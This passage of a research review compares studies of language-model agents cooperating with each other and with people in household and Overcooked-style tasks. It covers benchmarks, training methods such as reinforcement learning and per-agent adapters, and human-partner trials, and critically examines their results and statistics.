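They conclude that a second agent helps most when some of the information is false, because the agents can check different places and warn each other. The evidence for this is thin. Qwen3-VL-32B had nearly the same relative gain with false locations (28.8%) as with correct ones (28.6%). For two agents with correct locations, the main results also report higher success rates than this comparison does, at 80% instead of 75% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 94% instead of 89% for Qwen3.5-9B. With the higher rates, both models gained more from a second agent when the information was correct than when some of it was false. Only GPT-5-mini clearly fits the conclusion.

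Removing the locations had a much clearer effect. The GPT-5-mini pair's score fell from 92% to 34%, and the second agent made up for almost none of the loss. The agents had to search for objects by sight in this test, unlike in the CoCoBench test without images, and they did it badly.

### Why studies disagree about a second agent

The studies measure the benefit of extra agents in different ways:

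| Study | Models | Limit or measure | What the agents know | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARTNR | Llama 3.1 70B | Steps until both agents declare they are done | Objects are hidden | Two separate planners took 31% more steps than one agent |
| LLaMAR | GPT-4V | 30 steps, with every agent acting in each | Only what the agents have seen | Success rose from 37% with one agent to 62% with two |
| Liu and colleagues | 15 models, mostly from 2025 and 2026 | 60 steps shared by the team | Likely locations and completed sub-goals | Success rose for 10 of 15 models with a second agent |

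LLaMAR's test is the most favourable to teams, because adding a second agent doubles the number of actions available. In MECoBench, a pair gets 30 rounds, half as many as a single agent, so the total number of actions stays the same and a second agent helps only if the pair uses those actions better. A pair that matches a single agent's success rate has done so within half as many rounds, which makes the disagreement with PARTNR larger than it first appears.

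The information available to the agents is a more likely explanation. PARTNR's agents wasted much of their time on work their partner had already done. In MECoBench, every prompt lists the sub-goals the team has completed, and the agents usually know roughly where to look. Even without messages, two Qwen3-VL-32B agents matched one agent's success rate in half as many rounds. Central planning also reduces this repeated work, and PARTNR's pairs were slightly faster than one agent when they used it. The model matters too, since the InternVL3.5 models did worse in pairs than alone under the same conditions that helped most other models.

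None of these three measures counts the time the models spend thinking. CoCoBench also leaves it out, though an episode with Claude Opus 4.8 took almost five minutes for 22 decisions. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) includes this time in the test. Its agents collect resources and make tools in a two-dimensional world, where some resources need several agents to act together. An episode ends when the team runs out of either steps or real time, so a long discussion leaves less time to act.

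| Team | No messages | A leader instructs the others | Agents speak in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, GPT-5.4 | 809 ± 406 | 267 ± 174 | 182 ± 85 |
| 6 agents, GPT-5.4 | 691 ± 304 | 230 ± 167 | 35 ± 15 |
| 6 agents, GPT-5.4-mini | 87 ± 35 | 142 ± 89 | 27 ± 6 |
| 6 agents, Llama 4 Scout | 33 ± 8 | 51 ± 7 | 20 ± 12 |

The figures are average scores and standard deviations over five runs. With GPT-5.4, agents that never communicated scored highest by a wide margin, and doubling the team size gave no clear benefit. Having a leader helped the six Llama 4 Scout agents. It may also have helped GPT-5.4-mini, but scores varied too much between runs to be sure.

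Three GPT-5.4 agents with a leader completed 68 steps on average, compared with 100 for those that worked alone. They also scored fewer points per step, 4.0 compared with 8.2. This doesn't necessarily mean that the leader made worse decisions. The agents need wood and stone to make the tools for collecting iron and diamonds, which are worth far more, so an episode that ends a third early can miss most of the points. The teams with a leader also made fewer attempts to collect something without the right tools. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest opening a discussion only when a program predicts that the current plan will fail. In an example with GPT-5.4-mini, such a discussion led the agents to stop collecting wood and start making tools.

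## Experiments that train language models as policies or pair them with learned ones

Most of the comparisons so far are between a language model with no training on the task and a policy trained only on that task. They therefore can't separate the effect of the kind of network from the effect of the amount of task training. Language models are also neural networks, so they can be trained with the same methods as policies. CoLLAMA and PARTNR's smaller planner, for example, learned by imitating larger models, and other language models have learned by reinforcement learning.

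### Language models that learn from reward

Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*, adapted the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA to control one robot in simulated houses. Their system, LLaRP, replaces LLaMA's output layer, which normally predicts the next word, with a small network that chooses among 70 skills. Another small network converts camera images into vectors like those the model normally receives for words. The researchers froze LLaMA and trained only the two small networks, using PPO.

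The robot trained on 150,000 instructions, such as putting an apple in the fridge, and was then tested on 1,000 new ones in new houses. LLaRP completed 42% of them, compared with 25% for a conventional recurrent network that received the instruction from a language model as a single vector. ChatGPT completed 22% without this training, but it received no images, so its lower score is weak evidence of how much the training helped.

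A smaller network of the same design that had not been trained on text is a better comparison. It succeeded in 17% of the new tasks, and its performance levelled off after about 500 million training steps in the simulator, compared with 50 million for LLaRP. Training on text therefore seems to have made training in the simulator more effective. Reinforcement learning also worked better than imitation for any given number of episodes, even though the demonstrations came from a fully trained LLaRP.

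Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024), in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, combined the two methods. Their agent, GEA, first imitated 2.2 million successful episodes from robots, video games and phone apps. It then practised with PPO on three kinds of task:

| Task | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up household objects | 60.5% | 82.5% |
| LLaRP's household instructions | 15.5% | 50.0% |
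| Procgen video games, as a share of an expert's score | 36.1% | 44.0% |
| Average of the tasks that GEA did not practise | 69.5% | 70.5% |

Imitation alone fell short partly because expert demonstrations rarely contain mistakes. An agent that copies them has no examples of recovering from a missed grasp, and a small error can lead to situations the demonstrations never covered.

But reinforcement learning also needs a reasonable starting point, because a model that never succeeds has no successes to reinforce. On the object-picking task, reinforcement learning without imitation never raised the original model to the level that imitation reached. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) reports a similar problem with a 9-billion-parameter model, which failed in all 100 test situations before imitation.

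Training GEA took two days of imitation and one day of reinforcement learning on 64 H100 processors, or about 4,600 processor-hours. Both studies trained a single robot. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning* (2026) added reinforcement learning after imitation for teams of robots and reported average gains in success of 16% to 44%.

### A separate adapter for each agent

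Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, trained teams of language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, small enough to train on a single H100. They used three games:

- **Cleanup.** Seven agents share an orchard and a river. Apples grow only if the river is clean enough, but cleaning it earns nothing directly.
- **Overcooked.** Two cooks play mainly in Asymmetric Advantages, where each has a complete kitchen.
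- **Commons Harvest.** Seven agents eat apples from six patches. A patch stops growing for good once someone takes its last apple.

The models failed completely when they had to choose basic moves. In Cleanup, an untrained Qwen3 model fired its cleaning beam in 96% of its decisions and never turned to face the dirt. Reinforcement learning raised this share to 98% because no episode scored any points, which left no better behavior to reinforce.

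Mao and Perrault gave each agent a menu of options, their term for skills, such as "clean dirt at (4, 5)". Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the options for each game from its source code. A program then chose options at random for thousands of episodes and recorded which ones worked. It learned to hide an option in any situation where that option had failed at least five times and never succeeded. For example, it hid the option to start cooking when the pot was empty. This process took about 70 seconds on one processor core for the Overcooked kitchen. During play, ordinary code carries out the chosen option and finds the shortest path.

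All agents share one frozen language model, but each has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training can change. This lets the agents develop different roles. To train them, the team plays *K* episodes, and each episode *k* gets a score *R*ₖ, the team's total reward. The training rule compares that score with the others in the group:

*A*ₖ = (*R*ₖ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation. If four episodes yield 60, 80, 80 and 100 apples, then μ is 80, σ is about 14.1, and the values of *A*ₖ are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the choices in the 100-apple episode more likely and those in the 60-apple episode less likely. For each agent *i*, it minimises

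Loss*ᵢ* = −average of min(ρ*A*ₖ, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) *A*ₖ) + β KL(π*ᵢ* ‖ π_ref)

The ratio ρ is the new probability of a choice divided by its probability when the agent made it. The clip limits the incentive to change this probability. For example, once a choice from a good episode has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further no longer reduces the loss. The last term penalises the agent's policy π*ᵢ* for moving away from a reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

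Mao and Perrault then removed parts of the method, using the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. These are average results per episode:

| Version | Cleanup: apples | Overcooked: soups delivered | Commons Harvest: apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic moves, with or without training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Menu, no training | 0 | 0.2 | 77 |
| Menu, one adapter for the whole team | 0.1 | 2.3 | 90 |
| Actions written freely, one adapter per agent | 60 | 0 | 92 |
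| Menu, one adapter per agent | 93 | 6.8 | 96 |

The paper's main claim is that its method takes models from zero to competent play, where zero is the score of an untrained model choosing basic moves. In Commons Harvest, however, the action menu accounts for 77 of the 96 apples without any training. Competent play in the other two games depended on training. Cleanup required separate adapters because a single adapter could not produce both agents that clean and agents that eat.

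Each row comes from one training run. The full method also worked with three other small models, over five runs each. However, results in Cleanup varied a lot, and one model averaged 106 apples with a standard deviation of 51.

The study did not train a conventional network with the same menu, so it does not show that a language model is the best choice for this task. Other results on the same kitchen suggest that these models did not perform especially well. Their 6.8 deliveries are worth 136 points, about half of what GPT-4-turbo scored there without training, though the versions of the game may differ.

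### High scores without much cooperation

Mao and Perrault also examined the trained agents' behavior. In Asymmetric Advantages, they describe the pair as one worker and one idler. One cook chose to load onions about 69% of the time and also handled the later stages, while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. Neither passed anything to its partner.

That description may be too strong. When each cook played alone, one delivered four soups and the other two. The total of six is close to the pair's average, so the second cook may have been contributing a little on its own. Either way, the score does not show that they cooperated. The training rule allows a pair to score without cooperating because both agents receive the same *A*ₖ. If one cook does well while the other waits, training reinforces the waiting too.

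The result was the opposite in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make a soup alone. The trained pair delivered 7.6 soups on average, while each cook alone delivered none. The same training method therefore produced real cooperation when the task required it.

In Cleanup, three agents became eaters, three became cleaners and one barely moved, although nobody had assigned these roles. The eaters collected 57 to 60 apples each, which totals far more than the team average of 93, so these figures probably come from an unusually good run. Mao and Perrault checked the roles in only one training run.

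In Commons Harvest, the agents' behavior changed more than the score suggests. The untrained agents destroyed all six patches by about step 200. After training, about two agents harvested while the others mostly waited, and two or three patches survived to the end of the 400 steps. Over a longer episode, that restraint would probably have produced a much larger gain than the 20 or so extra apples seen here.

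### LLawCo: rules learned from failed episodes

Zhou, Gan and Cherian (2026), in *LLawCo*, trained language models by imitation, using the models' own episodes instead of a stronger model's. The name stands for Learning Laws of Cooperation. The method has four steps:

1. Two agents attempt the training tasks. After each failure, the language model reads the record and writes down the main reason. In one case, an agent kept asking its partner to put objects on the table but never picked any up itself.
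2. The model condenses these reasons into at most five laws. Qwen3 14B's laws were to plan with the partner before acting, communicate only when necessary, stop repeating actions that fail, carry objects independently, and confirm that everything is finished.
3. The model selects successful episodes that fit the laws. For each action in them, it writes a new reason that cites the most relevant law.
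4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce these reasons and actions. The laws also stay in its prompt during tests.

The training loss is the average of −log P(reason and action | situation). It has no reward term, unlike the rule Mao and Perrault used. Success is used only to choose which episodes the model imitates, so failed episodes affect the model only through the laws.

Zhou and colleagues tested LLawCo on PARTNR-Dialog, a version of PARTNR in which agents can send messages. ReAct agents without messages and CommPARTNR, which adds messages to ReAct, served as untrained baselines:

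| Model | ReAct, no messages | CommPARTNR | LLawCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 49% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen3 14B | 64% | 70% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 70% | 75% |

LLawCo's headline gain of 4.5% is its average lead over CommPARTNR, in percentage points. Its average lead over agents that never communicate is only about 2 points, and the silent agents did better with Llama 3.1 8B. LLawCo's advantage in speed is clearer. It needed fewer steps than silent ReAct with every model, and 17% to 23% fewer with the three larger ones.

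On TDW-MAT, LLawCo delivered 67% to 82% of the objects, depending on the language model it used. This was an average of 6.8 percentage points more than CoELA. A hand-written heuristic delivered 75%, which LLawCo beat with Qwen3 14B and Llama 70B but not with the two smaller models.

The laws affect the model's behaviour. In one test on TDW-MAT, Zhou and colleagues gave the model 100 situations in which it could send a message. It sent one in 55% of them without laws and in 92% with laws. Replacing "Begin with a Plan" with "Prioritize Immediate Action" lowered the figure to 19%. A person could therefore change how a trained agent behaves by editing a sentence, which is much harder with an ordinary learned policy.

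The benefit of learning the laws is less clear. With Qwen3 14B, removing fine-tuning lowered the success rate from 74% to 69%, and removing the laws instead lowered it to 67%. Hand-written laws gave 73%, about as good as the learned ones. With Gemma 3 12B, removing fine-tuning did not change the success rate.

The number of laws had as large an effect as any of these changes. Asking Qwen3 14B for three laws gave 68% and asking for ten gave 67%, both below the 70% that CommPARTNR achieved without training. Three complete runs with five laws gave 74%, 72% and 74%, so the result is repeatable, but it seems to depend on asking for five laws, and there is no obvious reason for that number.

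### Choosing among learned skills

Instead of being trained itself, a language model can choose among skills trained by reinforcement learning, roughly as SayCan did. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a shooting game in which two teams of two compete to hold a zone for eight seconds. Teammates have to cooperate, but the result also depends on how well they fight.

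Four small networks each learned one skill (moving to the zone, fighting, defending the zone, or retreating to recover health) through 10 million steps of PPO. The language model, Gemma 3 27B, reads a summary of the game about twice a second and assigns a skill to each team member. The networks choose movements 12.5 times a second, so the agents can react to an opponent while the language model is still working.

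Hösch and colleagues compared this team with two others. One used a hand-written behaviour tree that checks its rules in a fixed order. The other used "flat" reinforcement learning, in which a single policy learned the whole game over 30 million steps. Each pair of teams played 1,000 games:

| Match | Result | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree against flat policy | 72.2% to 16.8% | 11.0% |
| Language model with skills against flat policy | 67.0% to 19.2% | 13.8% |
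| Behaviour tree against language model with skills | 51.5% to 46.4% | 2.1% |

The flat policy lost despite scoring about two kills for every death. It tended to shoot from a distance instead of taking the zone. This suggests that dividing the game into skills helps, but not that a language model has to choose them, since the behaviour tree did at least as well. The results are compatible with anything from a one-point lead for the language model to an 11-point lead for the tree. The paper calls the two statistically equivalent because the difference between them was not significant, but that does not show they are equivalent.

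The comparison was also uneven. Each agent with the flat policy acted only on its own observations, while the language model and the tree had information about the whole team. The language model's prompt also included rules for when to use each skill and how to divide the roles, such as having one agent guard the zone while the other holds it. A programmer would put much the same rules in a behaviour tree. No team used a learned policy to choose among the four skills, which would have been the most direct test of the language model's contribution.

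The language model did better against people. It won 26% of 90 games against human teams, while the tree won 13% and the flat policy 1%. Nine of the 15 participants found it the most human-like opponent, and several said that it varied its tactics. A fixed set of rules may be easier for people to predict and exploit.

A system can also rely on a learned policy and use a language model only when something unexpected happens. In *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Offline RL and LLM Collaboration*, Atasever, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained agents to reach their goals on a grid without colliding. Training took about three hours and used paths from a conventional planner. When some goals changed partway through, the agents often kept searching near the old ones, so GPT-4o directed them for five steps before the learned policy resumed control.

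This raised the success rate by an average of about 3.5 percentage points when half of the goals changed, but by only 0.5 points when a quarter did. GPT-4o also received the positions of all agents, goals and obstacles, whereas each trained agent saw only a small area. A conventional planner with the same information could probably have directed the agents for those five steps too.

### New tasks and new partners

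Training usually helps a policy most on tasks like those it trained on. LLaRP almost always succeeded when it received familiar instructions in new houses, so its 42% success rate reflects difficulty with new instructions rather than new houses. It did poorly when it had to move three objects, after moving at most two in training. With 500,000 steps of further training on such tasks, it became almost perfect. The recurrent network needed three times as many steps, so the language model reduced the amount of training required.

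GEA's results show the same limit. Reinforcement learning greatly improved its performance on the three kinds of task used in that training, but raised its average on the others by only one point. Mao and Perrault wrote a new menu and trained new adapters for each game. Zhou and colleagues left out C-WAH because it has no training episodes. Neither study tested whether a team trained on one benchmark does better on another.

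Working with new partners may be a bigger problem. Mao and Perrault trained and tested their agents in the same teams, and both agents in LLawCo use the same model. Language models trained together with reinforcement learning could develop fixed roles and come to depend on them, a weakness that self-play also gives other policies. For example, if seven agents trained as cleaners formed a Cleanup team, the river would be clean, but there might be nobody to eat the apples.

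Language models can also learn from practice without changes to their weights. The coding agents that Chirra and colleagues tested revised their programs instead, and these programs also worked well with unfamiliar partners in another game, Yokai. But the agents had instructions to prepare for such partners, an objective that the training rules above don't include.

### Language models as stand-in humans

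A language model might serve as a human proxy without needing the usual recordings of human play. In *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, Justus and Baber (2025) tested how closely language models' choices match people's, but they did not train a partner.

Justus and Baber used the stag hunt game on a grid of 25 squares. Two hunters earn 5 points each if they catch the stag together, while a hunter can catch a hare alone for 1 point. The researchers prompted the model with the distances from each hunter to the stag and the nearest hare, and asked it to choose a target. They compared its answers in 15 layouts with earlier choices by 30 ordinary participants and two experts in game theory.

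They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.60 against the experts, while the ordinary participants scored 0.07. Justus and Baber take this as support for using language models as human proxies. But the model's choices resembled those of experts, and a home robot needs to train with partners who make ordinary people's choices, including the poor ones.

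Telling the model that it was "risk averse" made it choose hares more often, and telling it that it was "risk seeking" made it choose the stag more often. Prompts like these could provide varied training partners, much as hidden-utility self-play does by giving partners different preferences. In another test, the models moved around the grid one step at a time, and some of their paths looked similar to those of ten human players, though the study judged this from example paths and did not measure the similarity.

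Using a large language model directly as a training partner would also be slow. At one second per move, 10 million moves would take almost four months without parallel simulations. Justus and Baber suggest recording the model's moves and training another agent to imitate them. A small network trained this way could respond fast enough for reinforcement learning, but it would copy any behavior of the language model that differs from real people's.

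## Trials with human partners

A program that stands in for a person leaves out much of what people do with a poor partner, such as correcting it, working around it or ignoring it. Trials with real people include these responses. A partner can be useful by saving time, taking over some of the work, making success more likely or earning the person's trust, but these benefits don't always come together. For example, suppose a person clears a table in 10 minutes alone and in 11 minutes with a robot that carries a quarter of the dishes. The robot saves the person effort but makes the task slower, and the success rate stays the same.

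### PARTNR's robots with real people

Chang and colleagues tested PARTNR with 129 non-expert adults from the United States, who first practised on tutorial tasks. The results below cover 1,000 household tasks. The person controlling the simulated human worked alone, with a robot controlled by a second person, or with a robot controlled by a language model. The model was either Llama 3.1 70B with a ReAct prompt or the fine-tuned 8B version.

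| Team | Success rate | Steps | Sub-tasks done by the robot | Unnecessary actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – | 9% |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% | 15% |
| One person and the 70B model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% | 12% |
| One person and the fine-tuned 8B model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% | 13% |

Two people needed 22% fewer steps than one person working alone. A person working with a robot needed 40% more steps than a person alone when the 70B model controlled the robot, and 13% more when the 8B model did. The paper's summary figure, that people working with a language model need 1.5 times as many steps as two people, is for the 8B model. The ratio for the 70B model is 1.8.

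Both robots saved their human partners some effort. A PARTNR task has 4.7 goal conditions on average, so the 8B model took over roughly 1.2 of them and added about 400 steps. The 70B model took over about 0.75 and added about 1,200 steps. Some people might accept the 8B model's extra steps, for example if carrying things is painful, but the 70B model's are harder to justify. The person worked throughout the trial, so the results don't show how much time a robot could save by working while its owner is out.

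The robot did 59% of the sub-tasks when a person controlled it, so its inability to clean or pour does not explain its small share of the work when a model controlled it. The 70B model also did about 60% when its partner was another language model. A human partner probably finishes many of the sub-tasks while the model is still choosing one.

### Why success stayed high

With a simulated human partner, the 70B and 8B models had succeeded in 73% and 70% of tasks. Chang and colleagues attribute the higher rates with real partners to people's ability to adapt to the robot's mistakes. If the robot puts a cup on the wrong table, a person can move it, but the simulated human often failed to recover from such errors. The people also did most of the work themselves, so a 92% success rate is weak evidence of the robot's competence.

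The procedure raised the success rates too. Each team type had up to three attempts at a task. After a failed attempt, the program explained what had gone wrong, and the researchers kept the successful attempt if there was one. If a team succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in three is

1 − (1 − *p*)³

A *p* of 0.59 would be enough to give the observed 93% over three attempts, and 0.55 would give 91%. The real attempts were not independent, because people could learn from the explanations, but the calculation shows that success over three attempts can be high even when the first attempt often fails. The step counts come from the same selected attempts, so they leave out the time teams spent on failed attempts.

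### Response time and judgement

People finished about 820 steps sooner with the 8B model than with the 70B model, although the two models had needed almost the same number of steps in PARTNR's automated tests. Those tests did not count the time a model spent choosing an action. Response time probably explains much of the difference with people, since the 8B model had been more than eight times faster per decision. That speed gap may have been smaller in the trial with people, because Chang and colleagues ran the 70B model on more powerful hardware there.

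Slow responses alone should not make a team slower than one person, because the person could still finish in about 3,047 steps if the robot did nothing. People working with either robot took longer, so they probably also lost time waiting for it, repeating its work or looking for things it had moved.

The number of steps taken before the first object was picked up roughly indicates when this happened. People working alone took 2,459 steps to pick up the first object, and people with the 8B model took 2,165, so the robot seems to have helped with the search. But the mixed team then took about 1,280 more steps to finish, compared with about 590 for a person alone. It lost its early lead while moving objects, when the two had to divide the work. By these figures, people working alone spent about four-fifths of the task finding the first object, which is surprising enough to warrant some caution.

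### CoELA with eight people

Zhang and colleagues tested CoELA with eight people on the ten C-WAH household tasks. Each person completed ten trials, 80 in all. They worked alone, with CoELA, with a version of CoELA that could not exchange messages, or with the search-based planner from the earlier comparison. They controlled one agent by clicking on objects and could write to their partner in a chat box when messaging was available.

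The search-based planner also sent messages, but it used fixed templates to report a completed sub-goal, its next sub-goal or the objects it had seen. CoELA could respond to whatever the person wrote. In one trial, the person reported progress and suggested which rooms each of them should search. CoELA agreed and described its next move, and the two searched different rooms.

People finished in fewer steps with CoELA than with the search-based planner, and took longer with CoELA when messages were off. The first comparison is between two complete partners, so it doesn't show how much of CoELA's advantage came from better planning and how much from better conversation. The effect of messages is clearer because that comparison used the same agent. For pairs of CoELA agents, however, turning off messages made no significant difference.

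After each trial with a partner, people rated its communication, helpfulness and trustworthiness from 1 to 7. The trust question was whether they would feel safe doing the task with the agent or would rather work alone. CoELA's average trust score was 6.3 with messages and 4.7 without.

A sample of eight can reveal only a large, consistent effect. If people chose between two partners at random, six or more of the eight would still choose the first partner 14% of the time, and all eight would do so 0.4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.0003 for the difference in trust. Each person gave several ratings, so if their test treated every trial as independent, the *p*-value overstates the evidence. A gap of 1.6 points is still large enough to suggest that messages mattered to these participants. The study can't show how much messages would matter to, for example, older people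 or people who had lived with a robot for a month.

High trust is also not always desirable, because people who trust a robot may stop checking its work. This saves effort if the robot is reliable but causes failures if it isn't. The study did not measure whether people trusted CoELA more when its statements were correct.

### Splitting slow reasoning from fast response

A human partner keeps moving while a language model chooses an action. By the time the model responds, the person may have picked up the plate it chose, and the model then needs just as long to choose again. Newer models can still have this problem. Claude Opus 4.8 took about 13 seconds per decision in CoCoBench.

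*LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents HLA, an agent that divides its work among three programs running at different speeds. HLA plays a version of Overcooked with chopping, order deadlines and fires, and the human player can give it instructions by text or speech.

- **Slow Mind.** GPT-3.5 interprets the person's request, replies, and checks whether the agent has completed it.
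- **Fast Mind.** A compressed version of Llama 2 13B chooses the next of 21 skills, such as chopping lettuce.
- **Executor.** Ordinary code finds the path and makes each move.

Each request goes to both language models, Fast Mind and Slow Mind, at the same time. Suppose the agent has just chopped three tomatoes and the person says "one more". Fast Mind can start acting on those words immediately. Once Slow Mind infers that the person means one more chopped tomato, Fast Mind acts on that interpretation instead.

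Fast Mind scores each available skill *a* in state *s* by combining its own prediction with a value set by the programmers:

score(*a*) = log P(*a* | *s*) + α*V*(*a* | *s*)

*P* is the probability that the language model assigns to the skill, and *V* is the skill's hand-coded value for the game. The weight α is small while a request is outstanding and larger once the agent has completed it. For example, if the person has asked for lettuce, the model might assign a probability of 0.6 to chopping lettuce and 0.2 to serving a soup, with values of 0 and 2 respectively. With α at 0.2, lettuce scores −0.51 and serving scores −1.21, so the agent chops lettuce. If α were 1, serving would score 0.39 and the agent would serve the soup instead. The agent therefore follows the person's request until it is complete, then relies more on the hand-coded values.

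Liu and colleagues tested the full agent against one version without Fast Mind and another without Slow Mind. Sixty volunteers took part, 15 in each of four kitchens, and each volunteer played with all three agents. The first two columns of figures are response times from a separate test, and the other columns are average scores with human partners.

| Agent | Time to choose a skill | Time per move | Ring | Partition | Bottleneck | Quick |
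|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Mind and Executor | 4.16 s | 0.61 s | 81 | 33 | 102 | 61 |
| Fast Mind and Executor | 2.30 s | 0.28 s | 93 | 58 | 104 | 71 |
| Full HLA | 1.07 s | 0.08 s | 114 | 100 | 130 | 117 |

The full agent did best in every kitchen. On average across the four, it scored 42% more than the version without Slow Mind and 67% more than the version without Fast Mind. An order earns 15 to 20 points, so its lead in Partition and Quick was worth at least two orders. The volunteers also preferred it overall, by more than 30 percentage points over each of the other versions.

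Delays made the agents' actions less useful. Only 27% of the slowest agent's attempts to serve food were useful, compared with 100% for the full agent. By the time a slow agent acts, the action it chose may be impossible, or the soup may have burned.

The full agent had an advantage in understanding requests as well as in speed. Without Slow Mind, the agent had no separate check on whether it had completed a request, and in one test it kept making a soup after it had filled the order. It also completed 30% of a set of ambiguous requests, while both versions with Slow Mind completed 70%.

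The study shows that dividing the work this way improves a language model agent. It included no search-based or learned partners, and nobody played alone, so it does not show that the agent is a better partner than other kinds or that it saves a person time. In Partition, the players have to cooperate because neither can complete an order alone.

### Doing the reasoning before the game starts

*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, published in June 2026, removes the language model from live play. It uses GPT-4o to write two decision trees for Overcooked. The first predicts the partner's next action from the partner's last action and what the partner is holding. The second chooses the agent's action from that prediction and the state of the kitchen. GPT-4o then translates both trees into a Python program.

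In each of ten rounds, the program plays with a training partner, and GPT-4o reads a record of the game, finds a branch that wasted time, and rewrites it. The system keeps the new version if it scores at least as well as the best so far. In one kitchen, the first tree fetched a plate whenever a soup was ready, even if another pot still needed onions. The revised tree fetched an onion instead, unless every pot was full. Together with two other revisions, this raised the average score from 160 to 187.

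The finished tree responds 97% faster than the average of two agents that call a language model during play, one of which is ProAgent. With simulated partners, it scored about 8% more than ProAgent, averaged over the five standard kitchens. The paper's larger figure of 35% is the tree's gain over the average of all the rival methods, including weak ones such as plain self-play.

Twenty volunteers aged 18 to 30 then played with the tree. Nearly all were new to Overcooked, so they had at least five practice rounds. The full tree had the highest average score in all five kitchens. A version that predicted the partner's action but did not act on the prediction came second, and a version without any prediction came third.

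With simulated partners, the second of these versions had beaten the full tree in six of the ten combinations of kitchen and starting position. Using the prediction therefore seems to have helped more with human partners, perhaps because the simulated ones were less predictable. Researchers who relied only on simulated partners might have chosen the wrong version. But 20 people across five kitchens is a small sample, so the ranking could change in a larger trial.

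The researchers left ProAgent out of the trial because waiting for a language model before every action made it too slow for live play. ProAgent had done well against learned agents in simulation, where such delays don't affect the score. Without it, the trial can't show whether the tree plays better with people than a live language model does.

The tree also gives up the ability to hold a conversation or accept a new instruction during the game in exchange for speed. HLA can do both, but it still needs about a second to choose a skill after a request.

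### Learned partners with real people

Policies trained by reinforcement learning respond quickly enough for live play, and two trials from 2026 suggest that they can also adapt to strangers.

In one trial, Zhang, Liang and colleagues paired 73 people aged 19 to 72 with six learned agents, in random order. Each person played 200 steps with each agent in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP, the agent trained with varied partners in varied kitchens, scored highest on average, even though it had not trained in these two kitchens and four of the other five agents had. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

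CECP trained with partners of varying skill and also had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which requires anticipating what its partner will do. During the trial, it predicted people's movements better than chance, and more accurately for people who scored higher with it. Its estimate of each person's skill also roughly matched the experience they reported.

Tests with simulated partners showed how such an estimate could help. In one situation, CECP was holding an onion near two pots. The nearer pot held one onion and the other held two. With a skilled partner, CECP tended to use the nearer pot and leave the partner to add the last onion. With a less skilled partner, it more often used the other pot, where its onion would complete a soup.

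In the other trial, Biswas and colleagues tested NestRL, the method that trains an agent with partners that adapt, with 25 people. Each pair had to settle on one of three recipes without communicating. Each person played ten episodes with NestRL and ten with PACE, an earlier learned agent:

| Measure | NestRL | PACE |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a delivery | 79.6% | 52.0% |
| Time pressure felt by the person | 4.9 | 6.6 |
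| How adaptive the agent seemed | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| How proactive the agent seemed | 4.2 | 2.9 |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. Teams with NestRL also became more successful over the five episodes of a round, while teams with PACE did not. During training, NestRL learned to commit to a recipe early, which may give a person a clear plan to follow. A score alone would not show the benefit of lower time pressure.

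However, both trials used simple games with fixed rules, and none of these agents can take an instruction such as "leave the blue cup for my sister".

### The missing comparison

No trial found for this report gave the same people both a live language model partner and a partner trained by reinforcement learning. Biswas and colleagues also built a language model agent, but tested it only with simulated partners. The closest comparison in the studies above is Hösch and colleagues' shooting game, where people played against a language model team and a learned team, but a team that is hard to beat is not necessarily easy to work with.

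Scores from separate trials can't settle the question because the games, delays and forms of communication differ. For example, players could speak to their partner in HLA's trial but not in NestRL's. Removing only the messages changed CoELA's trust score by 1.6 points, so a fair trial would need to test the language model partner with and without conversation. It would also need to let the game continue while the model generated its output.

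The practical obstacles to testing language models with human partners seem modest. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), 40 people each played six rounds of Overcooked, with a different agent in each round and the agents in random order. A similar trial could include a language model fast enough for live play.

It would also help to have people play alone where the task allows it. Of the trials described here, only PARTNR's and CoELA's did this. The others can show that one partner is better than another, but not that either is better than no partner.

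A team's score can also obscure how much each player contributed. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved at Overcooked as they developed shared strategies. When a person played with a learned agent instead, any improvement by the person was hard to detect because the agent could do most of the task by itself. The researchers therefore counted the dishes that each player delivered. This measures individual effort better than the team's score does, but it doesn't count the work of a player who loads every onion and leaves the delivery to a partner. PARTNR's count of completed sub-tasks includes more of that work.

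## Evidence from physical robots

Most of the people in those trials worked with a simulated partner on a screen. A physical robot also has to cope with slippery objects, poor lighting and stairs, and it can block a doorway while its planner computes. Most physical tests of language model planners use one robot working alone. These tests are relevant to teams because a robot that cannot do its own share of a plan delays its partner.

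### How SayCan chose its next skill

For every skill on its fixed menu, SayCan, the kitchen robot from 2022, multiplied two probabilities:

score = P(useful next step | request, steps so far) × P(success | current state)

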